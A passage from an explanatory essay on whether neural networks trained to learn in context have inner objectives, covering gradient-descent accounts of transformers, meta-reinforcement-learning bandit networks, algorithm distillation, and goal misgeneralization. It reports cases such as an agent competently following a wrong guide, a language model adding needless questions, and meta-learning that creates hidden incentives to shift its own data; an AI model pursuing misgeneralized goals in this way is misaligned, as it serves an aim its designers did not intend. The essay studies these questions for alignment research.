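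They also gave these networks ordinary regression problems, written out as $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on. The networks had never trained on such problems, but their predictions improved with more examples. However, they treated every consecutive pair as an example, so they learned correctly that $x_1$ leads to $y_1$, but also falsely that $y_1$ leads to $x_2$. With three examples, a network would fit three true pairs and two false ones. The false pairs made the predictions worse overall, and at first the error rose as examples were added. Ordinary least squares fitted to the same consecutive pairs had the same problem. Training a special token to put between examples helped considerably.

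So the inner loss that suited the training sequences carried over to a task where it was slightly wrong. This is a small but real case of an inner loss that differs from what the network's user wants. But the mistake is about which data to fit, and it does not suggest that the network prefers some values of $y$ to others.

### Which algorithm, and which loss?

Several different algorithms can give the same answer. In the example with labels 2 and $-1$, softmax attention with the same keys and values also predicts 0.5, because both keys match the query equally well and the average of the labels is 0.5. So does ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights and has the solution

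$$w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are now the inputs. With $\lambda = 1$ this gives $(1,-0.5)$, exactly as one gradient step does. Other problems separate the three. For the query $(2,2)$, gradient descent and ridge regression predict 1, while softmax attention still predicts 0.5. If the first input is $(2,0)$ instead of $(1,0)$ and the query is $(1,1)$, one gradient step predicts 1.5 and ridge regression 0.3.

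Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, compared trained transformers with known algorithms on problems where the algorithms disagree. They proved that a transformer can carry out either gradient descent or ridge regression. After training on noiseless problems with eight unknown weights, a 16-layer network agreed most closely with ordinary least squares, the best fit without a penalty, and much less closely with one gradient step or with averaging the nearest examples. Changing the network's depth or the noise in the data changed which algorithm matched best. Large networks came close to the Bayesian predictions. In preliminary tests, they could also decode the fitted weights from the later layers.

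The claim that transformers learn by gradient descent is therefore too specific, even for linear regression. Gradient descent, least squares and ridge regression all reduce squared error, with or without a penalty, so this work is better evidence for a squared-error loss than for any one learning rule. It also doesn't rule out a network that computes the answer in a way that none of these algorithms describes.

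The loss is ambiguous too. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) showed that linear self-attention can also implement one gradient step on cross-entropy, starting from zero weights. Cross-entropy is the usual loss for classification, and it penalises giving the correct class a low probability. At zero weights, the model gives each of $C$ classes the probability $1/C$, so the gradient contains the correct label minus $1/C$. The $1/C$ changes the scores of all classes by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the final probabilities. The step therefore reduces to the same sum of labels weighted by inner products as before.

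A third loss also fits. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) derive linear attention from a loss used in older models of memory, which for a single example is $-y\,(w\cdot x)$. Its gradient at any $w$ is $-yx$, so in the running example the first step gives the same prediction, 0.5. The predictions differ from the second step onwards. Under squared error they go 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and settle at 1, while under the memory loss they go 0.5, 1, 1.5 and keep growing, because this loss has no minimum. It therefore matters that the trained regression layer kept matching gradient descent when von Oswald and colleagues applied it repeatedly, since a single application could not have distinguished these losses.

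In an online discussion, *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, the researcher davidad called the results "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". Nostalgebraist objected that if an optimizer doesn't have to cope with a change of objective, then any program counts as one, since one can always invent a function that is highest when the program does what it does. He accepted that the networks implement gradient descent on squared error, provided this isn't taken to mean that they contain a general gradient descent procedure that happens to be applied to squared error.

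His test seems too strict as a definition of an optimizer, because a route planner that can minimise only distance, and not tolls, still compares routes. The single attention layer doesn't compare anything. It also has squared error built into the form of its update, with no part that could be exchanged for another loss, whereas the learned optimizers of Andrychowicz's group receive the gradients of whatever loss an engineer chooses. The layer therefore doesn't meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires a search and an explicitly represented objective. A deep network that improves a fit layer by layer comes closer, at least for those who count gradient descent as search. Describing the single layer as gradient descent is still more informative than nostalgebraist's argument might suggest, because the description correctly predicted how the trained layer would fail on large inputs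 and what it would do when applied again.

### Evidence from language models

These networks are very different from language models. In a regression problem, the examples contain everything needed for the answer. If a prompt instead gives three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, fitting to the first three pairs cannot produce the fourth translation. The model must already have it stored in its weights, so the examples mostly help the model locate the task. Gradient descent on some internal loss could still play a part in this, but one would have to explain how the model turns words into a problem of that kind.

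Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that the regression work supports the claim that *some* transformer weights carry out gradient descent, but not the claim that ordinary pretraining leads to such weights. They give several reasons to doubt the second claim. At the size of the language model LLaMA-7B, von Oswald and colleagues' construction would need more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices to be zero, and LLaMA's real matrices have far fewer near-zero entries. The construction also contains the factor $\eta/N$, where $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt, and it is unclear how a model would adjust this factor as $N$ changes. Finally, the language model GPT-J stayed about equally good at learning from examples over a stretch of training in which its weights changed steadily, so no single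 set of weights can be responsible for that ability.

The argument about zeros is not very strong. A network can represent the same information in rotated coordinates, where the same operation has hardly any zeros, and von Oswald and colleagues had noted that their construction isn't unique.

Shen and colleagues' test of example order is better evidence. Gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, because it adds up their gradients. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight news-classification examples in ten different orders, and its output probabilities changed. They also compared learning from the prompt with fine-tuning all or parts of the model, and found that the two changed the model's outputs differently. They concluded that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent was still an open hypothesis.

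These results count against the idea that language models imitate fine-tuning in their activations, but they don't rule out an inner loss. The predictions of gradient descent also depend on the order of the examples if its loss gives recent ones more weight. In the running example, if the older of the two examples counts half as much as the newer one, one gradient step predicts 0 when $(1,0)$ comes first and 0.75 when it comes second. Both predictions come from descent on a squared error, with different weights on the examples. The tests also used models that are several years old.

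Other work has found in-context learning that doesn't seem to involve gradient steps. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten possible states. A Markov chain generated each sequence, using a fixed table that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current one. The researchers varied the number of chains used in training. To trace how the networks made their predictions, they replaced one internal connection at a time with its average value and measured how much the output changed.

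Two of the methods they found use the order of the states. In one, the first layer attaches the previous state to each state, and the second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and tallies what followed them. In the sequence A B A C A B A, B has followed A twice and C has followed it once, so the network would give B a probability of about 2/3. Researchers call this circuit an induction head, and it works on chains the network has never seen. In the other method, the network builds an internal summary of the whole sequence, uses it to identify which training chain produced the sequence, and retrieves that chain's probabilities from its weights. This method needs fewer observations, but it fails on new chains. Which method a network ends up with depends on how many chains it trained on and for how long.

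The second method is a form of task location, and researchers have traced the circuit responsible. Both methods predict better as the sequence goes on, with the weights frozen. The tally can be described as minimising a loss, since the observed frequencies are the probabilities that best fit the data, but nearly any successful learning rule minimises a loss in this loose sense. The network finds the frequencies by counting, without having to improve a guess step by step.

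Induction heads may also be the better guide to language models. Von Oswald and colleagues cite research showing that in-context learning improved sharply as these circuits formed in transformers trained on natural language. They see the copying in the first layer as preparation for gradient-based learning, but the two mechanisms differ in later layers. An induction head matches the current case to the most similar earlier ones, while least squares fits one rule to all the earlier cases. Von Oswald and colleagues found that matching similar cases works poorly when each point has many dimensions, which supports least squares in their own experiments. Text is different because exact repetitions of words are common and useful. Dragutinović and colleagues' results lie between the matching and least-squares accounts. They describe softmax attention as gradient descent in which nearby examples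 count more and the step size depends on the context, and report that trained one-layer networks use this solution.

### Layers that solve a regression by design

In MesaNet there is no doubt about the inner loss, because engineers wrote it into the network. Each attention head in a "Mesa layer" computes

$$\hat\Phi_t = \arg\min_\Phi\; \tfrac12\sum_{t'=1}^{t}\zeta_{tt'}\,\|v_{t'} - \Phi k_{t'}\|^2 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Phi\Lambda\Phi^\top).$$

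This is ridge regression from keys to values. The factor $\zeta_{tt'}$ lets the layer gradually forget older tokens, and $\Lambda$ penalises large weights. With no forgetting, the running example gives 0.5 for a penalty of 1 and about 0.91 for a penalty of 0.1. The layer finds the solution with conjugate gradients, a standard iterative method. It stops once the remaining error is small enough, so it runs more iterations on some tokens than on others. With no iterations, the layer reduces to linear attention with forgetting.

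Von Oswald and colleagues trained MesaNets with 140 million, 440 million and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text. At each size, MesaNet on average predicted held-out text better than comparable recurrent models and slightly different transformers with the same basic design. The recurrent models, including MesaNet, gained most on the early tokens of a sequence, but standard transformers did better on later ones. MesaNet was also worse than transformers at recalling specific details from its input, and it needs more computation than simpler recurrent layers.

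Regression layers work well in a language model, which makes it more plausible that ordinary transformers could benefit from learning something similar. This isn't evidence that they learn it, since a useful component doesn't have to resemble what training would have found without it.

MesaNet also shows that an explicit inner loss may reveal little about a network's objective. Engineers chose the form of the loss, but outer training set the matrices that turn each token into a key and a value, and these determine what the layer learns to associate. The network also has many inner losses, because every head in every layer solves its own regression at every token. A layer with eight heads solves 8,000 regressions on a text of 1,000 tokens. Each solution feeds into later layers, which may use it for almost anything.

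As in the bandit example, none of these losses favours one state of the world over another. Suppose the labels in the running example are a company's profits, and both change sign, from 2 and $-1$ to $-2$ and 1. One gradient step now gives $w = (-1, 0.5)$ and predicts $-0.5$ instead of 0.5. The loss falls from 1.25 to 0.3125, as before. A learner that wanted high profits would rank the two cases differently, but squared error gives them the same score.

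## What do meta-trained reinforcement learners pursue?

Unlike squared error, a reinforcement learning objective favours some outcomes over others, so a network trained on bandit tasks is a better candidate for having an inner goal than one trained on regressions. During training, the code uses each reward to update the weights, and the network also receives the reward as an input. Only the input remains once the weights are frozen, and we can't infer what the network does with it just from the fact that it was trained on rewards.

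### One reward, two channels

The number the network receives has no value of its own. Suppose engineers kept rewarding payouts in the training code but showed the network a 0 whenever an arm paid and a 1 whenever it didn't. Outer training should then produce a network that seeks zeros and plays as well as the original. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang and Kurth-Nelson, 2018), the paper that started the 2020 debate, uses meta-trained networks as a model of the brain. It notes that the input doesn't have to be the reward itself, since any signal that reliably accompanies reward would do, such as the taste of juice.

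In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, the trained network uses its reward input as a code for the best arm of a bandit. The bandit has eleven arms and allows five pulls. One of the first ten arms pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays a tenth of the winning arm's number, so a payout of 0.2 means arm 2 is the winning arm. The network pulls arm 11 first and then the winning arm four times, which earns 20.55 on average, compared with 11 for trying the first ten arms one by one until the winning arm turns up. Each possible reward has its own input line, so nothing in the input marks 5 as larger than 0.2.

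A network that gives up reward now for more later is not just picking the arm with the highest expected immediate reward. This behavior looks like the pursuit of a goal, but it doesn't require one. The code linking arm 11 to the arm it indicates never changed during training, so the fixed rule "pull arm 11, then pull the arm it indicates" earns exactly as much.

To find out what a network pursues, a researcher has to separate things that went together in training. Suppose a bandit network also sees coins drop into a tray, and in training the coins drop exactly when the reward input is 1. After freezing the weights, the researcher changes the machine so that the left arm gives a reward input of 1 but no coins, and the right arm gives coins but a reward input of 0. The network should settle on the left arm if it pursues the reward input and on the right if it pursues coins. But the habit "repeat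 the last arm after a 1, otherwise switch" also settles on the left, so the test can show which signal matters but not whether the network has a goal.

Giving the network a new way to get high inputs would help to distinguish the signal-seeker from the habit. For example, the researcher could add a lever that gives a 0 itself but makes the next ten pulls of either arm show a 1. If the network pursues high inputs and has had a chance to learn what the lever does, it should pull the lever despite the 0. If it only has the habit, it would respond to that 0 as it does to any other.

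### What the networks learned to do

Duan and colleagues gave their RL² networks several episodes in each new environment and trained them on the total reward over all of them. The activations carried over from one episode to the next, so exploring in the first episode could increase the total reward. In one task, a network had to find a target in a maze using only the view from its current position. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the target and lost 0.04 at every step. The best strategy is to search efficiently in the first episode and go straight to the target in the second.

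The networks also played bandits with up to 50 arms. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, random play earned about 250 payouts, RL² earned 439, and the Gittins index, an approximation to the best possible play, earned 464. To find the cause of the gap, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins method's choices, with no reward in the training objective. This network did as well as the Gittins method, and so earned more than the one trained to maximize reward. High earnings are therefore weak evidence about what a network was trained for, let alone what it pursues.

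The strongest behavioural evidence for an inner goal comes from the *two-step task*. Psychologists use it to distinguish habitual behaviour, which repeats whatever was followed by reward, from goal-directed behaviour, which depends on how actions lead to outcomes. Reinforcement learning researchers call the corresponding methods model-free and model-based. A model-based agent predicts the results of its options and compares them, as a network with an inner goal would have to do in some form.

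In Wang and Kurth-Nelson's version, going left leads to state A 80% of the time and to state B otherwise, while going right does the opposite. One state gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and these probabilities occasionally swap. If a model-free learner goes left, lands in B, and gets a reward, it becomes more likely to go left again. After the same experience, a model-based learner concludes that B is probably the better state and goes right. If it started with even odds, the chance that B is better is now 90%, so (ignoring swaps) going right has a 69% chance of reward and going left 31%.

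With frozen weights, the trained networks chose like the model-based learner, although a model-free algorithm had trained them. Wang and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2016, but they cautioned that it has other interpretations. For example, the network could track which state is currently rewarded, then go left if it is A and right if it is B. The chances of reaching A and B from each choice never changed during training, so outer training could build this rule into the weights, and the network wouldn't need to predict where either choice leads. The rule makes the same choice as a planner with the same belief about the states.

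*Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* adds reversals to the task that change where the first choice leads, and a cue announces each one. A simple pairing is no longer enough, but a four-entry table would be.

There is better evidence that these networks keep estimates than that they compare outcomes. When payout rates changed quickly, the networks' choices fitted the rule $q \leftarrow q + \eta(r-q)$ with a larger $\eta$ than when the rates were stable. The fit wasn't perfect, so the networks probably don't follow exactly this rule. Wang and Kurth-Nelson also found units whose activity tracked the last choice, the last reward and the current value of a choice. On the two-step task, they calculated reward prediction errors (roughly, the difference between the reward received and the reward predicted) from the network's own predictions. These errors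 closely matched those of a model-based algorithm ($r^2 = 0.89$) and were unrelated to what was distinctive about the model-free errors.

The network certainly represents expected reward, but actor-critic training requires it to. Its choices depend on the same activations as its reward predictions, but don't have to depend on the predictions.

### Tampering with the signal

Wang and Kurth-Nelson came closest to separating the two channels when they simulated other researchers' experiment on rats. The rats chose between a lever that always gave a small reward and a risky lever that sometimes gave a large one. The experimenters interfered with the rats' dopamine, a chemical messenger that, in the standard theory, carries reward prediction errors. Blocking dopamine when a lever delivered food made the rats choose that lever less often. Triggering its release when the risky lever gave no food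 made them choose it more often.

In the simulation, the safe arm gives a reward of 1, and the risky arm gives a reward of 4 with a probability of either 1/2 or 1/8. A critic network receives the rewards and predicts future ones, while an actor network chooses the arm. The actor receives its observation, its last action and the prediction error, but not the reward. Wang and Kurth-Nelson trained both networks normally, froze the weights, and then altered only the prediction error that the actor received. In one condition, they subtracted 4 from it whenever the risky arm gave a reward, so the actor received the same signal after a success as after a failure, even when the risky arm's expected reward was twice the safe arm's. In another, they added 1 whenever the risky arm failed.

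The actor's choices shifted much as the rats' had. The frozen network therefore follows its input even when the input no longer matches the payouts, so it doesn't simply have a fixed preference for one arm.

But this doesn't show that the actor wants high prediction errors. The signal was the actor's only information about payouts, so a network that pursued real payouts and relied on the signal as evidence would have made the same mistake. A driver whose fuel gauge is stuck on full will drive past the petrol station even if she wants to keep fuel in the tank. A fixed mapping from past signals to choices would also have produced different choices. Telling these possibilities apart would require giving the actor a second source of information about the payouts, like the coins in the tray.

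The simulation also has a problem as an account of brains. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* reports that activating or inhibiting animals' dopamine neurons at the end of each trial of a two-step task did not change their next choice, although checks in the same animals confirmed that the manipulations worked. Rewards still affected choices, apparently because the animals used them to infer which state was currently better. This is evidence against the idea that dopamine carries reward information from trial to trial, but it is compatible with Wang and Kurth-Nelson's broader point that another signal could carry it.

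### Imitating a learner

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, separated learning from reward more sharply than Duan's group had. They ran ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms on many separate tasks and saved each agent's whole history, from its first clumsy attempts to competent play. They then trained a transformer to predict the agents' actions by minimising

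$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_n\sum_t \log P_\theta\left(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\right),$$

where $h$ is the history of observations, actions and rewards on task $n$, and $o$ is the current observation. The rewards are part of the input, but the loss depends only on whether the transformer predicts what the agent did. Predicting a foolish action correctly counts as much as predicting a good one.

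In one task, an agent has 20 steps per episode to find an invisible goal on a 9 by 9 grid. It observes its own position and can locate the goal only by getting a reward there. In a typical history, the agent wanders at first and later walks straight to the goal. To predict the later actions, the transformer has to infer the goal's position from earlier rewards and estimate how much the agent has learned by then.

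Laskin and colleagues then froze the transformer's weights and let it choose actions in new rooms, with its own past actions and rewards as the history. The transformer's return, the total reward in an episode, rose over successive episodes. On a harder task with a hidden key and a hidden door, it was trained on fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible arrangements, but it came close to the best possible return on mostly new ones.

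This learning depended on training data that showed other agents learning. When Laskin and colleagues trained the same kind of network only on the actions of experts, it failed to explore or learn in most of their environments. When given a history of mediocre play to start from, it improved slightly and then stayed at about that level, whereas the network trained on learning histories kept improving until it was nearly optimal. The input also had to cover two to four episodes for this learning to work well, because a shorter history shows little improvement.

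The transformer's speed of improvement came from its training data, not from any pressure to earn more reward. When Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode of each history, the agents in the data seemed to improve faster, and the transformer learned to improve faster than the algorithm it was imitating.

So the transformer's return rises, at least in the first place, because it imitates agents whose returns rose. If engineers reversed the sign of the reward in the original agents' learning algorithm but still recorded the true rewards, the agents would learn to avoid payouts. A transformer trained on their histories with the same loss should then get a *lower* return as it gained experience.

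A network trained to predict the actions of a reward-seeking agent might still have an inner goal that nobody trained it to achieve. The easiest way to predict such an agent may be to work out which actions lead to rewards. A network that did this would select its actions by their expected outcomes, so it would have an inner goal by the definition used so far. Alternatively, the network might only predict what a learner with a given history would do next, without comparing outcomes.

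These possibilities come apart wherever the imitated algorithm predictably wastes reward. Laskin and colleagues used UCB as the source algorithm for their bandits. A common version of it pulls the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{T_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average payout of arm $i$ so far and $T_i$ is how often the algorithm has pulled it. The second term favours arms that it has seldom tried. Suppose that after 99 pulls, one arm has paid 56 times out of 80 and the other 8 times out of 19. At pull 100 their scores are 1.04 and 1.12, so UCB pulls the worse arm. If this is the last pull, whatever it learns is useless. A faithful imitator would also pull the worse arm, but a network that pursued return and knew that the game was about to end would pull the better one.

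In another of Laskin and colleagues' tests on ten-armed bandits, the reward was usually on an odd-numbered arm in training and on an even-numbered arm at test. The imitator did nearly as well as UCB, but RL² did worse, even though it had been trained to get high return. The difference probably has more to do with what the two learners assumed about the arms than with what they pursued. UCB treats all arms alike, so a good imitator does too, whereas RL² got more reward in training by favouring odd arms. A learner that does pursue reward will also choose the wrong arms if it is confident that the reward is there.

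*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) argues from this result that the frozen network must be running some reinforcement learning algorithm. That seems plausible, but identifying the learning rule doesn't settle whether the network chooses actions for their return or because the algorithm it imitates would choose them.

### Rewards in a prompt

Language models resemble Laskin's transformer more than the bandit network, since they are trained mostly to predict text. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for signs of reinforcement learning inside Meta's Llama 3 70B. They gave it a simple game in which going left or right earns nothing directly but leads to one of two states, where a second choice determines the reward. The model played 100 runs of 30 rounds each and often learned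 the best strategy. A smaller version with 8 billion parameters did no better than chance.

An algorithm that learns the value of future rewards fit the larger model's choices better than one that learns only about immediate rewards. Demircan and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error, $r + \gamma v_{s'} - v_s$, so the error accounts for only about a third of the feature's variation. But when the researchers switched this feature off, the model played worse and less like a temporal-difference learner. Switching off an unrelated feature did not reduce this resemblance.

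This is good evidence that the feature contributes to learning, which a correlation alone wouldn't show. But the prompt had told the model to maximise reward, so this isn't yet evidence that it pursues reward for its own sake.

Two further experiments make an inner goal a less likely explanation. In one, the model read the moves of another agent learning to cross a grid and had to predict the next one. The model's activations contained features that tracked the other agent's value estimates and errors, and switching off the error features made the model's predictions worse. So the model can represent how valuable a move is to another agent without pursuing that agent's goal.

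The other experiment had no reward. The model saw a random walk through a network of named points and had to predict the next point. Demircan and colleagues again found features that matched temporal-difference errors. This makes sense because temporal-difference learning doesn't need a goal to pursue. If the reward in the formula is replaced with a 1 for each visit to a particular point, the same update learns how often the walk will return there, and a positive error means only that the walk will return sooner or more often than expected.

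Song and colleagues tested whether language models can raise a score on more demanding tasks. They gave a model a problem, scored its answer, and put all its earlier answers and scores into the next prompt. For example, GPT-4.1 had to combine four numbers into 24 using basic arithmetic. Its answers improved as the record grew, and models showed similar improvements in creative writing, simulated science experiments and competition mathematics. Performance fell when the researchers removed the scores or shortened the record, as one would expect if the model learned from both.

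They call this a "duck test" for reinforcement learning, and it is fairly convincing evidence of learning from a numerical score. They also cite the hypothesis that everything we mean by goals can be understood as maximising reward. If that were a definition, any model that raised its score would have a goal, and there would be nothing left to investigate inside the model.

However, much of the behaviour that an inner goal would have to explain came from the prompt. It labelled each score "Reward". One version alternately asked for an answer unlike all the earlier ones and for the best answer the model could give in light of its highest-scoring attempts. Another version let the model choose between the two, but the prompt still described the choice. A capable model would presumably try to lower the same number if the prompt called it a penalty. If so, whether the model tries to raise or lower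 the number depends on how it reads the instructions, and it could learn from past attempts in the same way for either aim.

The help with exploration matters because language models have often been bad at it. Song and colleagues report that in earlier studies of bandits, the models often needed artificial interventions and still couldn't compete with standard algorithms. Demircan and colleagues also helped their model by choosing its actions at random for the first seven rounds. Those studies used models that are now old, so their results may reveal little about current ones. A failure to explore shows that learning from rewards and seeking information about them are separate abilities. The bandit network acquired both because outer training rewarded it over all 100 pulls, so an early pull that revealed the better arm led to more reward later. A failure to explore wouldn't prove that a model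 has no goal, since people who want to win also settle too early on the first machine that pays.

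## How can a learned learner go wrong on new tasks?

Suppose a frozen bandit network is run on a new machine and keeps pulling the worse arm. Its starting assumptions may not fit this machine, which makes its estimates wrong. It may be guided by some signal other than the payouts. It may be giving up payouts now for later ones that its engineers meant it to ignore. Or its activations may have reached values that never occurred in training, so its pulls follow no sensible pattern. All four failures lower the score, so the score alone doesn't show whether the network has the wrong goal.

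The most worrying case is often called *goal misgeneralization*. Rohin Shah (of the 2020 debate), Varma and colleagues use the term in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) for a system that can still do the intended task in a new situation but competently does something else that earned good scores in training. The reward can be entirely correct, as it was for a video-game agent that learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had always been, instead of to the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that a wrong reward and a wrong generalization can also occur together.

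Shah and colleagues say explicitly that their definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't require a goal inside the system. Their "goal" is a behavioural objective, meaning that an observer can view the behaviour as doing some task well. They treat mesa-optimization as one special case. So a learner can show goal misgeneralization because of a wrong inner goal, a false belief, or a habit that involves neither.

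### Telling a mistaken belief from a mistaken aim

A learner can have a mistaken belief, which more evidence should correct, or a mistaken aim, which persists even when its beliefs are right. Suppose one arm pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and a learner starts out 1,000 to 1 in favour of the left arm being the better one, when the right arm actually is. A failure on the left is four times as likely if the left arm is the worse one, so each failure divides the odds by four. Five failures in a row bring the odds just below even, and a learner that pursues payouts then switches to the right arm. A learner with the opposite goal would infer from the same observations that the left arm probably fails more often, and would stay with it.

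The more the second learner knows, the fewer payouts it gets. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the same point about agents that plan with a model of the world. A better model should make these agents less likely to fail through incompetence, but it can also make them more effective at pursuing the wrong goal if their measure of reward is biased.

The test can mislead if the learner assigns zero probability to the right arm being better. The odds that the left arm is better then stay infinite however often it fails, and someone who watches the learner pull the left arm a thousand times might mistake this fixed belief for a preference.

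### A prior that leaves out the new task

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) produced learners with this kind of prior in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained transformers on noisy linear regression problems with eight unknown weights and up to 16 examples. Before training, they drew $M$ sets of weights at random, and they generated every training sequence from one of these sets, with new inputs and noise each time. They then tested the networks on other sets of weights.

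They compared the networks with two ideal learners. One assumes that only the $M$ training tasks exist, and it averages their weights according to how well each task fits the examples so far:

$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_i p_i\, w^{(i)}}{\sum_i p_i}, \qquad p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \left(y_j - w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\right)^2\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The other allows for any weights, which makes it ridge regression.

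For example, suppose the only training tasks were lines through the origin with slopes 1 and $-1$, the noise variance is 0.25, and the new task has a slope of 3. After one example, with $x = 1$ and $y = 3$, the restricted learner's odds for slope 1 over slope $-1$ are $e^{24}$, or about 26 billion to one. More examples like it raise those odds further, even though slope 1 is wrong. Ridge regression estimates a slope of 2.4 after one example and 2.93 after ten.

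With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks behaved like the restricted learner. They did as well as possible on the training tasks and much worse than ridge regression on new ones. With more tasks, they behaved more like ridge regression. Training on more sequences per task made the networks more like the restricted learner below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and more like ridge regression above it.

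The reversal is surprising because the restricted learner is the best possible predictor on the training tasks, so the training objective favours it at every $M$. Above the threshold, the networks learned to solve new tasks even though this made their training loss slightly higher. Their implicit prior was therefore broader than the set of tasks they trained on. The networks also beat a version of the restricted learner that Raventós and colleagues had blurred by the best possible amount, so a blurred memory of the training tasks doesn't explain the result.

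The low-diversity networks need not have had a different aim. When the examples came from a task they had seen in training, they identified it and predicted well. Both ideal learners minimize squared error, and they differ only in which tasks they treat as possible.

In later experiments with Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues found evidence of two thresholds rather than one. With few chains, the network memorises them before it can develop the general method of tallying what followed each state. With very many, it seems unable to store them reliably and keeps the general method. In between, it learns the general method first and then loses it to memorisation as training continues. The time it spent using the general method grew roughly as the inverse square of the distance between the number of chains and the upper threshold, so halving that distance made this phase last about four times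 as long.

Raventós and colleagues had seen something similar in the networks below their threshold, which first approached ridge regression and later moved away from it. So whether a learner's prior is too narrow can depend on when its engineers stopped training, as well as on the tasks they chose.

A prior can also be wrong when the supply of training tasks is unlimited. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained transformers with 9.5 million parameters on linear functions of 20 inputs. They trained one network only on functions that used all 20 inputs, and another only on functions that used two. Each did well on new functions of the kind it was trained on and badly on the other kind. A third network, trained on an even mixture, did almost as well on each kind as the network trained only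 on that kind.

The 16 examples used in the main comparison can't determine 20 coefficients, so each network's predictions also depend on its prior. More examples should eventually correct the network trained on 20-input functions, because a function that uses two inputs is still linear, and 20 examples without noise determine it. More examples may not correct the other network, because its training tasks rule out most linear functions. A low score therefore doesn't show whether more examples would fix the error.

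### Following a bad guide

The best-known failure of a learned learner involves an agent from *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023). The agent moves through a simulated landscape with coloured spheres, and gets a reward of 1 for entering a sphere in the correct order and $-1$ for entering a wrong one. The order is new in each episode, and the agent has to find it out. With five spheres, a random guess at the whole order is right one time in twelve. In training, a bot programmed to visit the spheres in the correct order was often present. The bot disappeared at random times, so the agent had to remember the order and continue alone.

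Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always goes to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it, received repeated penalties, and on average over 100 runs did far worse than a randomly moving agent. Its inputs included its past rewards, so it had the information needed to detect the problem. Shah and colleagues constructed several of their other examples to show goal misgeneralization, but they found this one in an existing agent.

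They describe the agent's goal as imitating the demonstration. The agent kept following the bot even though every wrong sphere was evidence that the bot was wrong, so this wasn't an ordinary mistaken belief. But it could have been a belief the agent held with certainty. The bot had been right throughout training, and the agent may have learned as a fixed assumption that the bot's order is correct. Under that assumption, a penalty for following the bot has no explanation and gives the agent no reason to try another order.

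The agent kept visiting the spheres in the remembered order after the expert left, which is some evidence against the simplest version of the goal, staying near the expert. An agent with only that goal would have had nothing to do once the expert had gone. Either a goal or a habit of retracing the expert's route would fit both observations.

Suppose the agent first follows a real expert, learns the order, and earns rewards alone for a while before the anti-expert arrives. An agent that pursues reward and had only lacked information should now ignore the anti-expert. If the agent follows it anyway, ignorance of the order can't be the reason. But this still wouldn't prove that the agent doesn't pursue reward, because an agent that was certain the bot is always right could conclude that the order had changed.

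Lack of skill may be part of the explanation. In a simpler arena with four spheres and no obstacles, Bhoopchand and colleagues watched the agent learn during training first to follow the bot, then to remember the bot's order, and finally to test orders itself and use the rewards to find the right one. By then it no longer depended on the bot and outscored it. An agent at this last stage would presumably abandon a bad guide. One that has never learned to test orders has no better way to find the right one, although it would have scored higher by standing still than by following.

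Bhoopchand's group has suggested training with a wider range of partners, so that the agent learns to imitate selectively. This may well work, but retraining changes the weights, so even if the new agent ignores bad guides, that wouldn't show whether the original agent had the wrong belief or the wrong aim.

### Asking for the value of 6

Shah and colleagues found a milder failure in Gopher, an older language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it a prompt with ten worked dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions with exactly two unknowns, such as $j + o - 6$, and asks for both values before answering. The model then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, so it had not just learned to ask two questions. But when asked to evaluate $6 + 2$, it tended to ask a needless question first, such as "What's 6?", even though the prompt had said that the computer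 gives the answer once it knows all the values.

According to Shah and colleagues, the misgeneralized goal was to ask the user at least one question before answering. All ten examples fit that rule as well as they fit the intended one. One could apply the test by adding an example with no unknowns, in which the computer answers at once. If the needless questions then stopped, the model would seem to have had a mistaken belief.

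But the belief would be about what the model was supposed to do. The model gets its task from the prompt, so evidence about the task can change both what it tries to achieve and what it believes. The distinction between belief and aim works well when a learner's aim is fixed in its weights, but much less well when the learner infers its aim from the same text as everything else.

### Paying now to gain later

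A learner can also respond to the right signal over the wrong period. Engineers sometimes want a system to ignore the future. For instance, a news recommender should predict what its readers will click on today without making them more predictable tomorrow. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked whether adding an outer loop of meta-learning can undo this restriction.

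One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

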